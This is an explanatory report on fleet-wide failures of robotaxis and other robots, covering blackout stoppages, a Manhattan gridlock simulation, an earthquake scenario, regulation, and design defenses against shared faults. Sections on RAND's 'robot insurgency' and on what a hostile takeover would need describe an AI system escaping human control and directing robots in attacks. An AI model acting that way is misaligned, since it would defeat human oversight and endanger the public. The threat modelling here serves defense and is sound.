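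Confidential access for regulators would address much of the competitive and security argument against disclosure, and some companies seem open to it. Aurora offered Markey's office a briefing that would protect its proprietary information, and Tesla was willing to discuss alternatives "through the appropriate channels". Waymo objected to putting the data in a letter that might become public without legal protection. But under these offers, the companies would still decide what to show. A regulator with a legal right to the logs could choose its own samples and ask follow-up questions.

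Confidential access helps only if the regulator has people who can analyze the data and the power to act on what they find. City officials and outside experts also cannot check the regulator's conclusions when access is confidential. California already receives stoppage data under confidentiality claims, but San Francisco's emergency services could not learn from it how the robotaxis would behave in a blackout.

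An auditor that the company selects and pays has a reason to avoid a harsh verdict, even if it does honest work. The regulator could instead select the auditor and bill the company. The regulator could also decide which tests the auditor must perform, so that the company couldn't leave out tests for a loss of the back end or a surge in requests.

The public could benefit from such an audit without seeing the full logs. A short summary could give the largest number of robots that stopped within ten minutes, the longest wait for an agent, the cause and the correction. Other operators would benefit too. If Baidu had published the cause of the Wuhan stoppage, its competitors could check their own fleets for the same weakness.

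## How bad could a fleet-wide failure or takeover be?

Fleet-wide failures have blocked streets, delayed emergency crews and left people without rides. Researchers have hijacked single robots in tests and simulated a citywide standstill, but so far people have only argued that a mass attack with robots could happen. The table ranks the outcomes from least to most severe.

| Outcome | What has happened | What tests or simulations have shown | What people have only argued |
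|---|---|---|---|
| Lost service | Wuhan went about four months without Baidu's robotaxis | – | A city loses its main form of transport |
| Blocked roads and emergency crews | Stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan | Stopped cars cut Manhattan into disconnected parts | An earthquake strands thousands of robotaxis |
| Interrupted supplies or care | Accidents at single warehouses | – | Shortages, or patients left without help |
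| Deliberate physical harm | Hackers chased pets with vacuum cleaners | Researchers hijacked a car, and made a humanoid rush at a reporter | Many cars crash on command |
| Use by a hostile state or an AI system acting against human control | No known case | Separate steps only, such as access to thousands of robots | A coordinated attack on a country |

The order reflects the worst case of each kind. One car blocking an ambulance can do more harm than ten thousand hijacked vacuum cleaners.

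### When people depend on the robots

Losing a robot service is a nuisance as long as people have a substitute. California's driverless taxis carried passengers nearly five million miles a month by September 2025 but made up only a fraction of the state's taxi trips, according to Our World in Data. However, substitutes can fail at the same time. San Francisco's light rail and the regional trains also had to cut service during the city's December 2025 blackout (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

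Even a single car can block an emergency crew. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) mentions a Waymo car that blocked ambulances in Austin during an active shooter emergency. A fleet-wide stop makes this more likely because it leaves many cars in the road at once, often during a disaster, when ambulances are already busy.

In July 2021, three robots collided and started a fire in a London warehouse run by the online grocer Ocado, which had to cancel orders. That physical accident was confined to one building, but a software fault could stop robots in many warehouses on the same day. The harm would depend on what the robots handle and how soon people could take over. Insulin, for example, often can't wait the three days that most parcels can.

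Care could be the most sensitive case. Suppose that 40 residents of a nursing home each need 15 minutes of lifting or turning every four hours. That is ten hours of work every four hours, enough for two or three people. If robots do this work and the home keeps only one caregiver on at night, a robot failure leaves that caregiver needing ten hours to finish a round that is due every four. Few homes depend on robots this way today, and the danger comes from cutting staff rather than from buying robots.

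### Manhattan in pieces

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated an attacker suddenly stopping many cars in Manhattan. They began with a single road, where simulated drivers followed the car ahead and changed lanes to keep up their speed. Then they stopped some of the cars at random.

Traffic halted completely wherever stopped cars in neighboring lanes stood too close together for another car to pass between them. The stopped cars formed an unbroken barrier across the road, an effect physicists call percolation. Such a barrier closes the road at once, even in light traffic, whereas an ordinary jam builds up gradually.

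The model treats two stopped cars in adjacent lanes as a barrier if their centers are less than 14 meters apart along the road. Let s be this distance, L the length of a two-lane road and n the number of stopped cars in each lane. There are n² pairs of cars that could form a barrier, and the probability that at least one does is:

1 − [1 − (s/L)(2 − s/L)]^(n²)

On a one-kilometer, two-lane road, each pair of stopped cars, one in each lane, has a 2.8% chance of forming a barrier. Six stopped cars per lane make 36 pairs, so the probability that the road is blocked is about 64%. On a three-lane road, three cars have to line up, so the probability falls to about 15%. The formula closely matched both the simulations and the recorded positions of real cars on an American highway.

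Vivek and colleagues then calculated this probability for every street on a digital map of Manhattan. They closed streets at random with those probabilities and checked which intersections could still reach each other. With up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometer of lane, only small areas were cut off, and nearly every hospital and fire station could still be reached. At about 13 cars per kilometer, the network broke into separate parts, and above 20, almost every street was blocked.

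Thirteen cars per kilometer is about 10% of what the lanes can hold, or 30% of the cars in medium traffic. At rush hour a smaller share is enough, because more cars are on the road. According to *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), Georgia Tech's announcement of the study, stopping 20% of rush-hour cars would freeze traffic in Manhattan, and stopping 10% would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly. According to StateScoop, 20% is about 50,000 cars at rush hour but only 2,500 at 3 AM.

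Some assumptions make the result too mild. The model spreads the stopped cars at random, whereas an attacker could choose the worst places, and it leaves out jams that spill over from one street to the next. It also ignores blocked intersections because a car that stops at a random moment is rarely in one, but many robotaxis in San Francisco did wait in intersections. Other assumptions make the result too severe. The model assumes that nobody tows a car or drives over the sidewalk, and it closes every single-lane street as soon as the attacker stops any cars in the city, even if none is on that street. The researchers made no claim about how likely such an attack is.

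### How close is San Francisco?

Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025, according to Axios. Their share of the city's traffic is uncertain, but Manhattan offers a basis for a cautious estimate. StateScoop's figures imply that Manhattan has about 250,000 cars at rush hour. If San Francisco had only a fifth as many, 1,000 robotaxis would make up 2% of the cars on its roads, compared with the 20% that would freeze Manhattan.

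The number of stopped cars per kilometer is a better measure than the share of cars stopped, because the same share blocks less road when traffic is light. StateScoop reports that 2,500 stopped cars in Manhattan would be about one per kilometer, which suggests roughly 2,500 kilometers of lanes. San Francisco covers twice the area and probably has at least as many kilometers of lanes. Its 1,000 robotaxis would then amount to at most 0.4 per kilometer, about a thirtieth of the density at which Manhattan's road network broke down.

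But failures too small to stop a whole city can still do harm. In the December blackout, three badly placed robotaxis hindered emergency crews. In one run of the simulation, 2,500 stopped cars left Manhattan as a whole connected but blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighborhood just south of Central Park. Robotaxis can cluster like this too, as they did after the fireworks in July 2026.

### An earthquake in a city that depends on robotaxis

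The self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman told Axios that the blackout was "a preview of what will happen when there's an earthquake". The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told US senators in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026) that a large earthquake or a regional outage would be "many orders of magnitude worse".

This could be true of the consequences, because an earthquake creates hundreds of emergencies at once, but it can't be true of the number of stopped robotaxis in San Francisco today, since most of the city's fleet was already in the blackout area. Smith was also thinking of a future in which people rely on these cars much more.

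A hypothetical city has 10,000 robotaxis and 2,500 kilometers of lanes, and many of its residents no longer own a car. An earthquake at 5 PM cuts the power and the mobile networks while 6,000 of the robotaxis are on the road.

In the first minutes, the cars have to deal with dark traffic lights, rubble and police officers' signals without advice from a remote agent or word from the company about the blackout. Suppose four in five cars keep going or park out of the way, and the other 1,200 stop in traffic lanes. A lost connection could realistically strand cars even without an earthquake. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a group of stranded robotaxis, reportedly cut off because a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile network.

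**The first hour.** If the 1,200 cars are spread evenly, there is about one for every two kilometers of lane. By Vivek and colleagues' formula, they block less than 1% of one-kilometer stretches with two lanes. But if half of the cars are on the busiest tenth of the streets, those streets have 2.4 per kilometer of lane, and about 15% of their stretches are blocked. An ambulance that has to cross five such stretches finds them all open 44% of the time. It can try to detour, but the earthquake will have closed some of the other routes.

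Crews that clear 60 cars an hour need 20 hours to clear all 1,200, and they also have to get through the traffic. On the first night, police and firefighters would have to move many of the cars themselves. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) suggests that better remote assistance and remote driving could relieve first responders, but both depend on the networks the earthquake has cut.

In an evacuation, people can't book a car until their phones and the cars are back online, and the cars can't charge without power. If 5,000 working cars each have 200 kilometers of range left and the nearest safe town is 50 kilometers away, each can make two round trips. With three passengers per trip, they can take 30,000 people to safety. If 200,000 residents without cars have to leave, most will need buses.

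The outcome depends heavily on how many cars stop without obstructing traffic. If 19 in 20 did so instead of four in five, only 300 cars would stop in the lanes, and the share of blocked stretches in the busy area would fall from 15% to about 1%. The drop is steep because blocking two lanes takes two cars. An earthquake would also cause chaos among human drivers, some of whom would abandon their cars in the road, so robotaxis that parked themselves reliably might make the streets easier to clear.

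Smith and Wansley (2026), in *Regulating Robotaxis*, doubt that companies will keep spare cars for emergencies on their own. A company has little reason to pay for cars that otherwise stand idle, and many states forbid it from recovering the cost by charging more during a disaster. California, for example, generally limits price increases for essential goods and services to 10% in a declared emergency. Smith and Wansley want officials to decide how many robotaxis the state's emergency plans require, divide the duty to provide them among the companies by market share, and perhaps subsidize the spare cars.

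They also want companies to test their emergency plans in simulations. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports that Koopman has proposed a full-dress rehearsal in San Francisco. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, think companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size.

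### Robots under someone else's command

A government could immobilize robotaxis in its own territory without hacking them. According to Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, officials could have mapping companies mark roads as closed, jam wireless signals, or put out traffic cones that the cars are programmed to respect. When Boston asked residents to stay indoors during the search for a bomber in 2013, 19,000 National Guard troops deployed to the city, by his account. In a city full of driverless cars without steering wheels, a few calls to companies might stop most traffic. Goodall worries that governments would then impose such lockdowns more often and for longer.

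Remote staff could not get everyone moving again, even if their employer wanted to defy the order. Goodall estimates that about 19,000 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. On average, about 12 million vehicles are on the road at any moment, so if all of them needed help at once, each operator would have to handle more than 600.

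*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organization RAND, describes the most severe scenarios. It considers what could happen if robots were combined with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. A criminal might use a hijacked robot to stalk or assault one person, and an organized group might run a terror campaign. A hostile state, or an AI system that had escaped human control, might direct robots across the country in what the paper calls a "robot insurgency".

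Their main example is a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks. Other vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railway. The attack endangers a million people who live or work nearby and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. If robots have taken over much of the repair work by then, there may also be too few trained people to restore what the attack destroyed.

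The scenario assumes that AGI exists, that millions of robots are in use, that many of them combine mobility with skillful hands and enough computing power to run advanced AI on board, and that attackers find a weakness many of them share. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, and they give no probability for an attack. They expect the benefits of robots to exceed the risks in most settings.

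Their warning that robots will vastly outnumber the officials who oversee them exaggerates the danger, because it compares worldwide projections of robots and AI users with the federal workforce of one country. The port attack would also require a large supply of explosives, which attackers could not get just by hacking robots.

Their recommendations follow from the idea that a robot can't misuse an ability it doesn't have:

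- Give each robot only the hardware and functions its job requires, and prefer specialized robots to general ones.
- Keep AGI out of the software that controls mobile robots, and use narrower AI instead.
- Install updates only by cable at authorized charging stations.
- Equip robots with receivers for signals that tell them to shut down safely or stay away from a site.
- Ban armed general-purpose robots for civilians, and keep even simple robots out of the most sensitive military sites.
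- Set up public institutions to enforce the rules, and counter China's efforts to dominate the robot industry.

Limiting what robots can physically do is the most convincing of these measures because it works whoever the attacker is. For example, a vacuum cleaner without arms can't pick up a knife. The shutdown signal is riskier, since anyone who learned to imitate it could stop every robot in range. Updating by cable would keep out an attacker who relies on a wireless connection, but not malicious software that carries the company's own signature. Vermeer and colleagues concede that almost any broad restriction on what robots can do has an economic cost.

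### What would a hostile takeover need?

An attacker would need access to many robots, enough of them in one place, charged batteries, bodies that can do harm, and time to act before people switch them off. The table shows how far these conditions hold in 2026.

| Condition | Robotaxis | Humanoids | Vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to many at once | No public demonstration | Researchers found a way into any connected Unitree G1 | Researchers and a customer reached hundreds or thousands |
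| Enough in one place | Yes, in a few cities | Rarely | Many in a city, but usually one per home |
| Charge | Hours of driving | A few hours at most | Usually an hour or two |
| Ability to cause serious injury | High | Moderate | Low, except for mower blades |
| Harm before people can stop it | Possible within seconds | Possible for people nearby | Unlikely in most cases |

None of these robots meets every condition for a long campaign. Robotaxis come closest to meeting the conditions for a short, violent attack, and the main unmet condition is an attacker's access to the cars. Waymo's remote agents only advise its cars, so an intruder who took over their workstations could confuse the cars but should not be able to steer them into a crowd. To do that, the intruder would probably need to get malicious software past the signature check or find a serious flaw in the cars.

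*A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) describes how two hackers hijacked an ordinary car, a Jeep, over the internet in front of journalists, and how criminals used more than 400,000 connected devices to overload websites in the Mirai attacks of 2016. Attackers have therefore both controlled a vehicle remotely and gained access to devices on a mass scale, but separately. Stopping a fleet of cars is easier than steering it, because the cars are built to stop when something seems wrong.

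RAND's scenario also depends on an AI system that can direct thousands of robots toward a goal. AI has advanced quickly since the paper appeared in September 2025, so the shortage of capable robot hardware is probably the bigger obstacle now.

### Reasons for doubt, and how long they will last

**The fleets are small.** Counterpoint's estimates total about 54,000 humanoids worldwide for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. If 1% of them were in Boston, the city would have 540, many in laboratories or shows. Boston has about 2,000 police officers, based on Goodall's figure of one for every 317 residents.

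Robotaxi fleets could become large enough to invalidate this argument sooner. In December 2025, San Francisco had about 1,000 of Waymo's 2,500 or so cars. If it kept that share as Waymo grew to its planned 20,000, it would have 8,000, or about 3 per kilometer of lane. That is a quarter of the density that split Manhattan. But if half of the cars were on the busiest tenth of the streets, those streets would exceed that density, with 16 per kilometer. San Francisco's share will probably fall as Waymo enters more cities, so these estimates are high.

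**The robots are varied.** An attacker who controls Waymo's cars doesn't also control Amazon's warehouse robots. Smith and Wansley point out that if hackers ground one robotaxi company's fleet, a competitor can carry its passengers, unless the same attack works on both. This protection disappears if one company dominates a city, which they consider a real possibility because large fleets have lower costs and shorter waits. Among humanoids, two vendors already supply about three quarters of new machines, and several Unitree models have shared keys.

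**Batteries run down.** A humanoid that has to recharge after a few hours can't hold a building for long, and people can cut the power to its charger. This limit would be weaker for robots that swap their own batteries, especially if they also ran the site's power supply. Short battery life doesn't protect against a car that does its damage in ten seconds. Dead batteries can also make a blockage worse, as they did in San Francisco in July 2026.

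**Other targets are easier.** The San Francisco blackout began at a single substation, and the robotaxis were only part of the trouble that followed. Ordinary connected cars also far outnumber robotaxis. Vivek and colleagues counted over 40 million in the United States in 2019. They calculated that if hackers stopped all the cars of one of the four largest brands in New York at rush hour, there would be a more than 40% chance of Manhattan's streets splitting into disconnected pieces. With two brands, the chance would exceed 95%. So for now, a large carmaker's servers may be a more tempting target than Waymo's.

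This is a good reason not to treat robots as the most urgent threat to a city. It will be a weaker reason if robots take over deliveries, repairs and care, because an attack on them would then do more damage. An attacker could also cut the power and let stranded robotaxis delay the repair crews.

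## Which design choices keep a fault from reaching the whole fleet?

A fault stays small when few robots depend on the part that failed and each of them can reach a safe state without it. Signed software and staged rollouts help against bad updates, but server outages and mistaken commands need other defenses. Most of these defenses come from ordinary computing. So does most of the evidence for them, because robot companies have published little about how well their precautions work.

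### Working without the network

If a robot can end its job safely without the back end, an outage only causes a delay. The robot has to store what it would otherwise request, such as its map, its current task and the places where it may stop. Bogle and Corpuz recommend "partition-tolerant design", meaning software that keeps working when a network failure cuts the system into parts that can't communicate. Hicks (2025), in *When trust in robotics comes down to the Internet connection*, emphasizes better networks that lose no data. He works for Cisco, which sells network equipment. Better networks make outages rarer, but a robot still needs a plan for the ones that happen.

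Security measures can undermine offline operation. Suppose a robot's digital identity lasts two hours and the robot renews it halfway through. If the renewal service fails, the first robots drop out after an hour. With a 12-hour identity, all the robots could survive an outage of up to six hours. But a thief could also use a stolen identity for up to 12 hours, unless the company noticed the theft and revoked the identity.

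An offline robot also misses warnings. When Waymo restricted its whole fleet because of floodwater in April 2026, a disconnected car would not have received the new limits. It therefore makes sense to let a disconnected robotaxi finish its trip and then park, rather than let it drive all day on old information.

### Smaller groups and smaller commands

Splitting a fleet into groups replaces rare failures of the whole fleet with more frequent failures of a single group. For this to work, each group needs its own servers and signing key, and staff must not change all the groups at once. The company has to pay for more servers and apply each fix to every group's servers. DJI's first patch for its vacuum cleaners missed some of its servers, and that mistake is easier to make when a company runs ten separate back ends.

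The company also has to decide which robots to group together. If each group of robotaxis serves one district, a failure can fill that district with stopped cars. If the groups are spread across all districts, the same failure stops one car in ten across the city, which leaves more room to drive around the stopped cars and keeps some service running everywhere. Mixing groups is harder in a warehouse, where two traffic coordinators would have to share the same aisles.

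Limits on commands protect against typing errors as well as intruders. In February 2017, an Amazon engineer meant to take a few servers offline but entered the command incorrectly and removed far more. The error disrupted many websites for about four hours. Amazon then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any command that would leave too few running.

A company with 3,000 robots could let a command reach at most 50 of them a minute. If staff noticed a mistake after five minutes, it would have affected 250 robots instead of the whole fleet. The limit has to run on a separate system with its own keys, since an intruder who controls the operators' console could otherwise switch it off. But a useful command would also take an hour to reach every robot.

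The company can require two people to approve the most dangerous commands. Hawaii introduced such a rule after an emergency management employee sent a false missile alert to the whole state in January 2018. The correction took 38 minutes, partly because the agency had no prepared message to cancel the alert. The employee had mistaken a drill for a real attack, but colleagues knew it was a drill, so a second person would probably have stopped the alert. Two-person approval helps less if both people see the same wrong data, or if the second person approves everything out of habit.

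It can also delay an urgent repair. Agility appears to address this with what Bogle and Corpuz call "break glass" access, an emergency way around the normal permissions. They pair it with temporary permissions and connections that the company can audit afterward.

### Who should be able to stop a robot?

A local emergency stop, such as a button on the robot, can work without a network. But someone has to be close enough to press it, which may mean approaching a dangerous machine. Stopping a whole fleet this way is also slow, because people have to go to every robot.

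A central stop command can reach every connected robot within seconds. If an update made robotaxis brake too late, the company would want to use it immediately. But an intruder or a confused employee could use the same command to fill a city's streets with stationary cars. The command also can't reach robots that have lost their connection. The company could make those robots stop too by programming every robot to halt when it no longer receives a regular signal from the company's servers, but then every server outage would stop the whole fleet.

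One compromise is to let a single employee send only mild commands to the whole fleet. That employee could tell all the cars to accept no new trips, or to finish their trips and park. An order to stop immediately would reach only a small group of cars unless a second person approved sending it to more. An intruder with one employee's access could then cost the company an evening's income, but would have a harder time blocking the roads.

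Since 1 July 2026, California law has required that a remote operator be able to immobilize a driverless car, let emergency officials move it, or move it as the officials direct (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*). The law does not limit how many cars one operator may immobilize.

How a robot stops also matters. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. In category 0, the machine cuts power to its motors immediately. In category 1, it brakes under power and then cuts the power. In category 2, it brakes and leaves the power on.

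| Robot | Main danger of cutting power at once | Better fallback | Who should restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on an expressway | Other vehicles hit it | Drive to the shoulder or an exit | Remote staff, after checks |
| Humanoid carrying a load | It falls and drops the load | Put the load down, kneel, then cut power | Someone who can see the area around it |
| Lawnmower | Usually little | Cut power to blades and wheels at once | Someone standing next to it |

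At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs nearly 100 meters to stop. A robotaxi that stops in a lane just beyond a bend may not leave drivers behind it that much room. If it takes 20 seconds to reach the shoulder at an average of 70 km/h, it travels almost 400 meters, so it needs backup steering, brakes and computing that can work for that distance after the main system fails. If it can no longer see the road, stopping in the lane may still be the least bad choice.

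This case is hypothetical for now for Waymo in California, because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

Putting down a box and kneeling takes a humanoid robot several seconds, which is too long if it is pressing someone against a shelf. In that case, its arms should release immediately while its legs keep it balanced. This works only if the fault is not in the balance software, so people should stay out of the area where the robot could fall. For a robot 1.7 meters tall, that area extends at least 1.7 meters in every direction.

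The vendor of a robotic lawnmower can reasonably have the power to stop the blades remotely but not to restart them. A stopped mower is rarely in anyone's way, and after a false alarm the owner only has to walk across the garden to restart it. Restarting is more dangerous than stopping, because a child may have come close in the meantime. The same rule would be impractical for robotaxis, because crews could need days to restart a whole fleet by hand.

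### Planning for everyone to call at once

After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo added an alert for surges in requests and a message that marks a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors in March 2026 that cars receiving this message "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

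This removes the cause of the December backlog if the message arrives. Phone masts also need electricity, and many have only a few hours of battery power, so Waymo has to send the message early. As a backup, a car that passed several dark lights and then lost its connection could treat this as a sign of a blackout. The message does not prevent questions about other subjects, such as fallen power lines or police officers directing traffic. Waymo's filing describes the system but gives no test results.

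More agents would help with all kinds of questions, but they would be expensive. An earlier version of SB 1246, a California bill on driverless vehicles, would have required one remote worker for every five robotaxis at all times, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. A fleet of 3,000 would need 600 people on duty, compared with about 70 at Waymo in February 2026. If each can answer one question a minute and the cars normally send 50 a minute, more than 90% of the workers would be idle on an ordinary day. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected to the "rigid, prescriptive rules" in an early version of the bill.

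The final law has no fixed ratio. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they identify in their own planning, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. A company that plans for too small an emergency could therefore meet the capacity requirement and still run short. Companies are also excused from the staffing duty when the mobile network fails for reasons outside their control, as it probably would in a large earthquake.

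The company then has to send people. Cal Cities' *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) points out that existing law didn't require help on the scene. From 2028, companies must dispatch a technician immediately when a car blocks traffic or an emergency official asks for one. San Francisco counted 63 manual retrievals in the blackout. If each took a technician 40 minutes, including the drive through congested streets, clearing them all would take 42 hours of work. To finish in three hours, the company would need 14 technicians nearby.

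Legislators dropped a 20-minute arrival target, and the DMV will write guidelines on response times instead. The fines are small for a large company. It can be fined up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Had the law applied during the blackout, Waymo would have owed at most $30,000 under this provision for the three cars known to have hindered emergency crews.

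The threat to a company's permit is more serious. Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When robotaxis from Cruise, owned by General Motors, blocked emergency crews in 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now order such a cut, or limit where and when the cars drive. The freeway ban shows how such a limit can contain one fault without ending the whole service.

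Companies and fire departments can test their plans by practicing them. In a drill, a company could disconnect 20 parked cars while dispatchers call its hotline and firefighters try to move the cars. If 31 calls arrived within an hour and each took ten minutes, the hotline would need at least six people to keep up, and more to answer quickly. SFCTA reports that after the blackout, San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo and the city's agencies to develop joint emergency protocols with the county transportation authority. A drill would show how long each step in those protocols takes.

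California's new data will give only a partial answer. Companies must report "immobilizations" to the DMV and state whether several cars were immobilized at once, which helps identify common causes. But the definition covers only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive. Most of the stops in the blackout wouldn't count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

### Can a city order robotaxis to leave?

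Since 1 July 2026, California's emergency officials have been able to order driverless cars out of an area. An official sends the company an "emergency geofencing message" with a location and a duration, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The company must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Violations can lead to the restriction or suspension of a company's permit, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

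Such orders can prevent problems that are hard to fix later. In August 2025, a driverless car got stranded near a grass fire close to Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. During the December blackout, a Waymo car entered an area that firefighters wanted it to avoid, and a firefighter had to deal with it in person.

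The law has several gaps:

- The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. A car stuck in a traffic jam or without a connection can't comply.
- An official first has to tell the company that the agency wants to use the system, and the company then has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. A city that waits until the earthquake is too late.
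- The law defines an emergency as "sudden" and "unexpected". The crowds after the July 4 fireworks were predictable, so it is doubtful that San Francisco could have used the power to keep robotaxis away beforehand.

From July 2028, companies must also confirm within two minutes that they have received an order, which will help officials notice when one doesn't arrive.

A forged order could empty a neighborhood of robotaxis or send them all into the surrounding streets, so companies have to verify the sender. They have only two minutes, which is too little time for a committee to review the order, but they can prepare by agreeing on credentials with each city and approving this type of command in advance. Each order must also specify a duration, which limits the damage from a mistake because the order expires unless an official extends it.

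### Two suppliers and one cloud

A warehouse with robots from two makers can keep some of them working when one maker's software fails, but it has to train staff on both systems and stock two sets of spare parts.

Designers can get variety more cheaply by keeping the main software uniform and adding a small, separately written program that can only bring the robot to a safe stop. This program should run on its own processor. Separately written programs can still share mistakes, but one with a much simpler job is easier to test and probably has fewer of them.

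Buying robots from two makers also gives less protection than it seems to if both makers use the same suppliers. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud disrupted the rival messaging services Snapchat and Signal. Two robot brands could likewise fail together if they rely on the same cloud service, or if their processors share a security flaw. Contracts with two mobile providers may offer little protection too, since some providers rent capacity on another company's network, and competing networks can share masts and power lines.

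Suppose a buyer uses robots from two makers, and each maker's service is down 1% of the time. If the outages are independent, both services are down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each maker's downtime comes from a cloud provider they share, both are down about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. Before paying for a second maker, a buyer should ask both makers which cloud region, mobile network and main chips they use.

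### Checking a fleet of 3,000

A hypothetical company runs 3,000 robotaxis in several cities. It has split them into ten groups of 300, each with its own servers and signing key, and believes that no single failure can stop more than 300 cars. To check this, its engineers list every part that the cars share and ask how many cars would stop if it failed, for how long, and who could restore them. A car counts as stopped if it can't carry passengers, even if it has parked safely.

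| Shared part that fails | Cars that stop | For how long | Who can restore them | Car-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group's servers | 300 | 2 hours | The company's engineers | 600 |
| One group's signing key, after a theft | 300 | 5 days | Technicians at the depots | 36,000 |
| Identity service for all the groups | 3,000 | 3.5 hours on average | The company's engineers, if they can log in without it | 10,500 |
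| Cloud region that hosts six groups | 1,800 | 8 hours | Only the cloud provider | 14,400 |
| Mobile network in the largest city | 1,000 | 6 hours | Only the mobile carrier | 6,000 |
| One of two remote assistance centers | Up to 200 at rush hour | 1 hour | The company, by moving work to the other center | Up to 200 |
| Computer model used in every car, after the discovery of a dangerous flaw | 3,000 | 30 days | The computer's maker and the company together | 2,160,000 |

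The ten groups are less separate than the company thought, because they all depend on one identity service. Its two-hour identities expire between one and two hours after it fails, so a five-hour outage takes the average car out of service for three and a half hours.

The engineers may also be unable to log in and repair the failed service because their login depends on it. Facebook had this kind of problem on 4 October 2021, when a mistaken maintenance command disconnected its data centers and the outage disabled many of the internal tools its engineers relied on. The company in the example needs a separate emergency login, which it should protect carefully and test regularly.

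What to fix first depends partly on how often each part fails. If every group loses its servers twice a year, the fleet loses 12,000 car-hours a year to these 20 small failures, compared with an average of 7,200 a year from a cloud failure every two years. But if one stopped car in 20 ends up in a traffic lane, the cloud failure leaves 90 cars in the way at once, while the failure of one group's servers leaves 15, so a company that worries mainly about ambulances should start with the cloud.

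The identity service is the cheapest to fix. If identities last 12 hours and cars renew them halfway through, a five-hour outage no longer stops any cars. The company could also pay for standby cloud servers in another region, which might cut an eight-hour outage to one hour if the switch to them works. A second mobile carrier would help in the largest city only if it didn't share the first one's masts and cables. The computer flaw is the hardest to guard against, because a second type of computer would need its own software tests and spare parts. The company may reasonably decide to accept that risk.

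The accuracy of the figures depends on how well the engineers know their system. The engineers can test the figures by switching off one part at a time for a single group of parked cars, which may reveal a dependency that nobody had listed.
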